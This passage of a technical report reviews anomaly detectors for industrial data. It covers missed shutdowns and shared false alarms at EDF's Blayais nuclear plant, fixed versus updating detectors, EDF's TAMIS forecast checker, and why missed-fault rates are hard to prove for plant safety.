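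### Missed events and shared false alarms at a nuclear plant

EDF, the main French electricity company, has a much longer record of a real fault. Its Blayais nuclear plant takes cooling water from the estuary of the Garonne and Dordogne rivers, and decaying leaves can clog the intake filters. Severe clogging can trigger an automatic reactor shutdown.

Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, applied 29 detectors to hourly data from April 1996 to June 2021. The data include the pressure difference at the filters of each of the four reactors and how often it exceeded a limit. They also include wind speed, water levels at two distances from the plant and the flow of both rivers. Clogging caused 20 shutdowns in six periods. The team trained the detectors on the first quarter of the record without removing the two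 fault periods in it.

The team looked at the six highest peaks in each detector's anomaly score to see which events the detectors agreed on. Most detectors found periods 3 and 4, the most obvious clusters of shutdowns. Few found the isolated events in periods 2, 5 and 6. If the periods are numbered by date, period 2 was in the training data, so some detectors may have learned it as normal. That would not explain why most detectors missed periods 5 and 6.

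Many detectors also raised the same false alarms. One was on 20 March 2007, when an unusually strong spring tide followed a high river flow. These conditions carry leaves to the intake, and the team suggests that staff may have acted early enough to prevent a shutdown. If so, the danger was real, and the alarm counted as false only because the labels record just shutdowns.

Two other shared false alarms, on 20 July 2012 and 4 July 2013, coincided with planned shutdowns of reactor 1. The measurements were unusual on those days, but the staff knew why. Giving the detectors the maintenance schedule might have prevented these alarms, just as giving a solar-plant detector data on where the heliostats point would help it.

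Agreement between detectors is therefore evidence that something unusual has happened, but not that it is a fault. Averaging the scores of all 29 detectors ranked among the six best methods. Averaging only the best few did better, but picking them requires labelled faults.

### Whether detectors should keep learning

Of the 29 detectors, 19 stayed fixed after training and 10 kept updating as new data arrived. In the clogging study, the typical fixed detector did better than the typical updating one, even though updating might be expected to help with drift. The best single detector, however, was one that updated.

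A larger comparison had a similar result. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?*, tested fixed and updating detectors on 200 series of real measurements from 17 datasets. The fixed detectors did better in most settings, often by a wide margin. The team found that the data had changed over time in 73 of the series. The gap was narrower on such data, but the updating detectors still did not outperform the fixed ones.

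The team's explanation is that most updating methods look for single unusual points, while many real anomalies are unusual stretches of otherwise plausible values. Their results are a reason to distrust existing updating methods, but they are weaker evidence against retraining a good fixed detector every few months on data that someone has checked. That approach would also reduce the risk of learning a slow fault as normal.

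### From a benchmark to a daily report

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a detector that EDF staff use every day to check the company's electricity-production forecasts for the next day. Each forecast consists of 48 half-hourly values, and an undetected error could disrupt supply planning. TAMIS learned from labelled examples rather than from normal data only, and it does not monitor plant sensors. The study's datasets contain 6,931 labelled days, 376 of them anomalous. Despite these differences, its developers had to solve problems that any detector in daily use would face.

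The biggest problem before TAMIS was the number of alarms. The study's datasets cover 9,453 series, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 95 false alarms a day if every series had a new forecast daily. TAMIS ranks the anomalies and emails experts a short report of only the highest-ranked ones. The experts said this made their work more efficient, but Vautier and colleagues do not give the number of alarms before and after. However, nobody sees errors that rank too low for the report.

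Speed and interpretability also mattered more than in a benchmark. The most accurate version of TAMIS had an AUPR of 85.6% on the main dataset, but the team chose a simpler version with an AUPR of 83.7% because it was 2.4 times as fast and the system had to run on ordinary processors. The chosen version uses 20 features of each day's values, such as the maximum and the largest jump, which experts can often trace to a physical cause.

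The main dataset also had gaps, with at least one missing value on 20% of the labelled days. Benchmark datasets often have such gaps filled in or removed, but at EDF a gap can itself indicate a problem, so TAMIS counts missing values as one of its features.

Averaging detectors without using labels worked well on the clogging data but reached an AUPR of only 14.7% on the main dataset. A method that succeeds at one plant can therefore fail on other data from the same company.

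TAMIS's AUPR fell by about 34% when the team trained it on the main dataset and tested it on separate data from thermal power stations. The test data contained only 12 anomalies, so the exact figure is uncertain. In daily use, most false alarms came from data unlike the training data.

For a new production unit with no labelled history, EDF plans to start with a general model and retrain it as experts confirm or reject its alerts. This is a practical way to collect labels, but only for cases the model has already flagged. A type of error the model misses may never enter the training data unless experts also check a random sample of unflagged cases. Vautier and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their features, some of which they chose using types of anomaly that experts had already seen.

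### Missed faults and plant safety

None of these studies describes a detector that can shut down a plant. ForecastAD and DensityAD provide information for maintenance, and Patra describes the solar project with the engineering company John Cockerill as predictive maintenance. TAMIS provides advice to experts who review forecasts. The distillation detectors ran on recorded data, and EDF does not use any of the clogging detectors in operation.

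When a detector only advises operators, a missed fault leaves the plant as well protected as it was before the detector was installed, provided that nobody relaxes other checks because it has raised no alarm. A detector that shut the plant down automatically would have to be far more reliable. With 300 normal images a day, even a 0.01% false-alarm rate would stop the plant about 11 times a year.

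A low missed-fault rate would not be enough either, because it applies only to the kinds of fault tested. Nasim, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical and Neural Network for Real Sensor-Data-Driven Anomaly Detection in Nuclear Applications*, trained an autoencoder on temperature readings from a furnace at Idaho National Laboratory. It found 97% of the anomalies, but these were sudden jumps that the team had added to the data, so the result does not show how the detector would handle a slow drift or a frozen reading. Its false alarms all came during the furnace's start-up, which lasted less than 2% of the experiment but reduced precision from 98.9% to 76%.

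There are also too few real faults to prove that a missed-fault rate is low. If the six clogging periods at Blayais were independent, a detector that misses 39% of such events would still have a 5% chance of finding all six. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 independent faults without a miss, which is more cases of freezing than any solar plant could collect.

Measuring recall by image instead of by incident can hide a dangerous delay. If a fault lasts for 100 images and the detector flags the last 80, its recall is 80%, but the first alarm comes 20 images late. At one to five minutes per image, that is a delay of 20 to 100 minutes. Misdirected heliostats ruined a dozen tubes in six minutes, so protection against that kind of accident has to work even when the detector raises no alarm.
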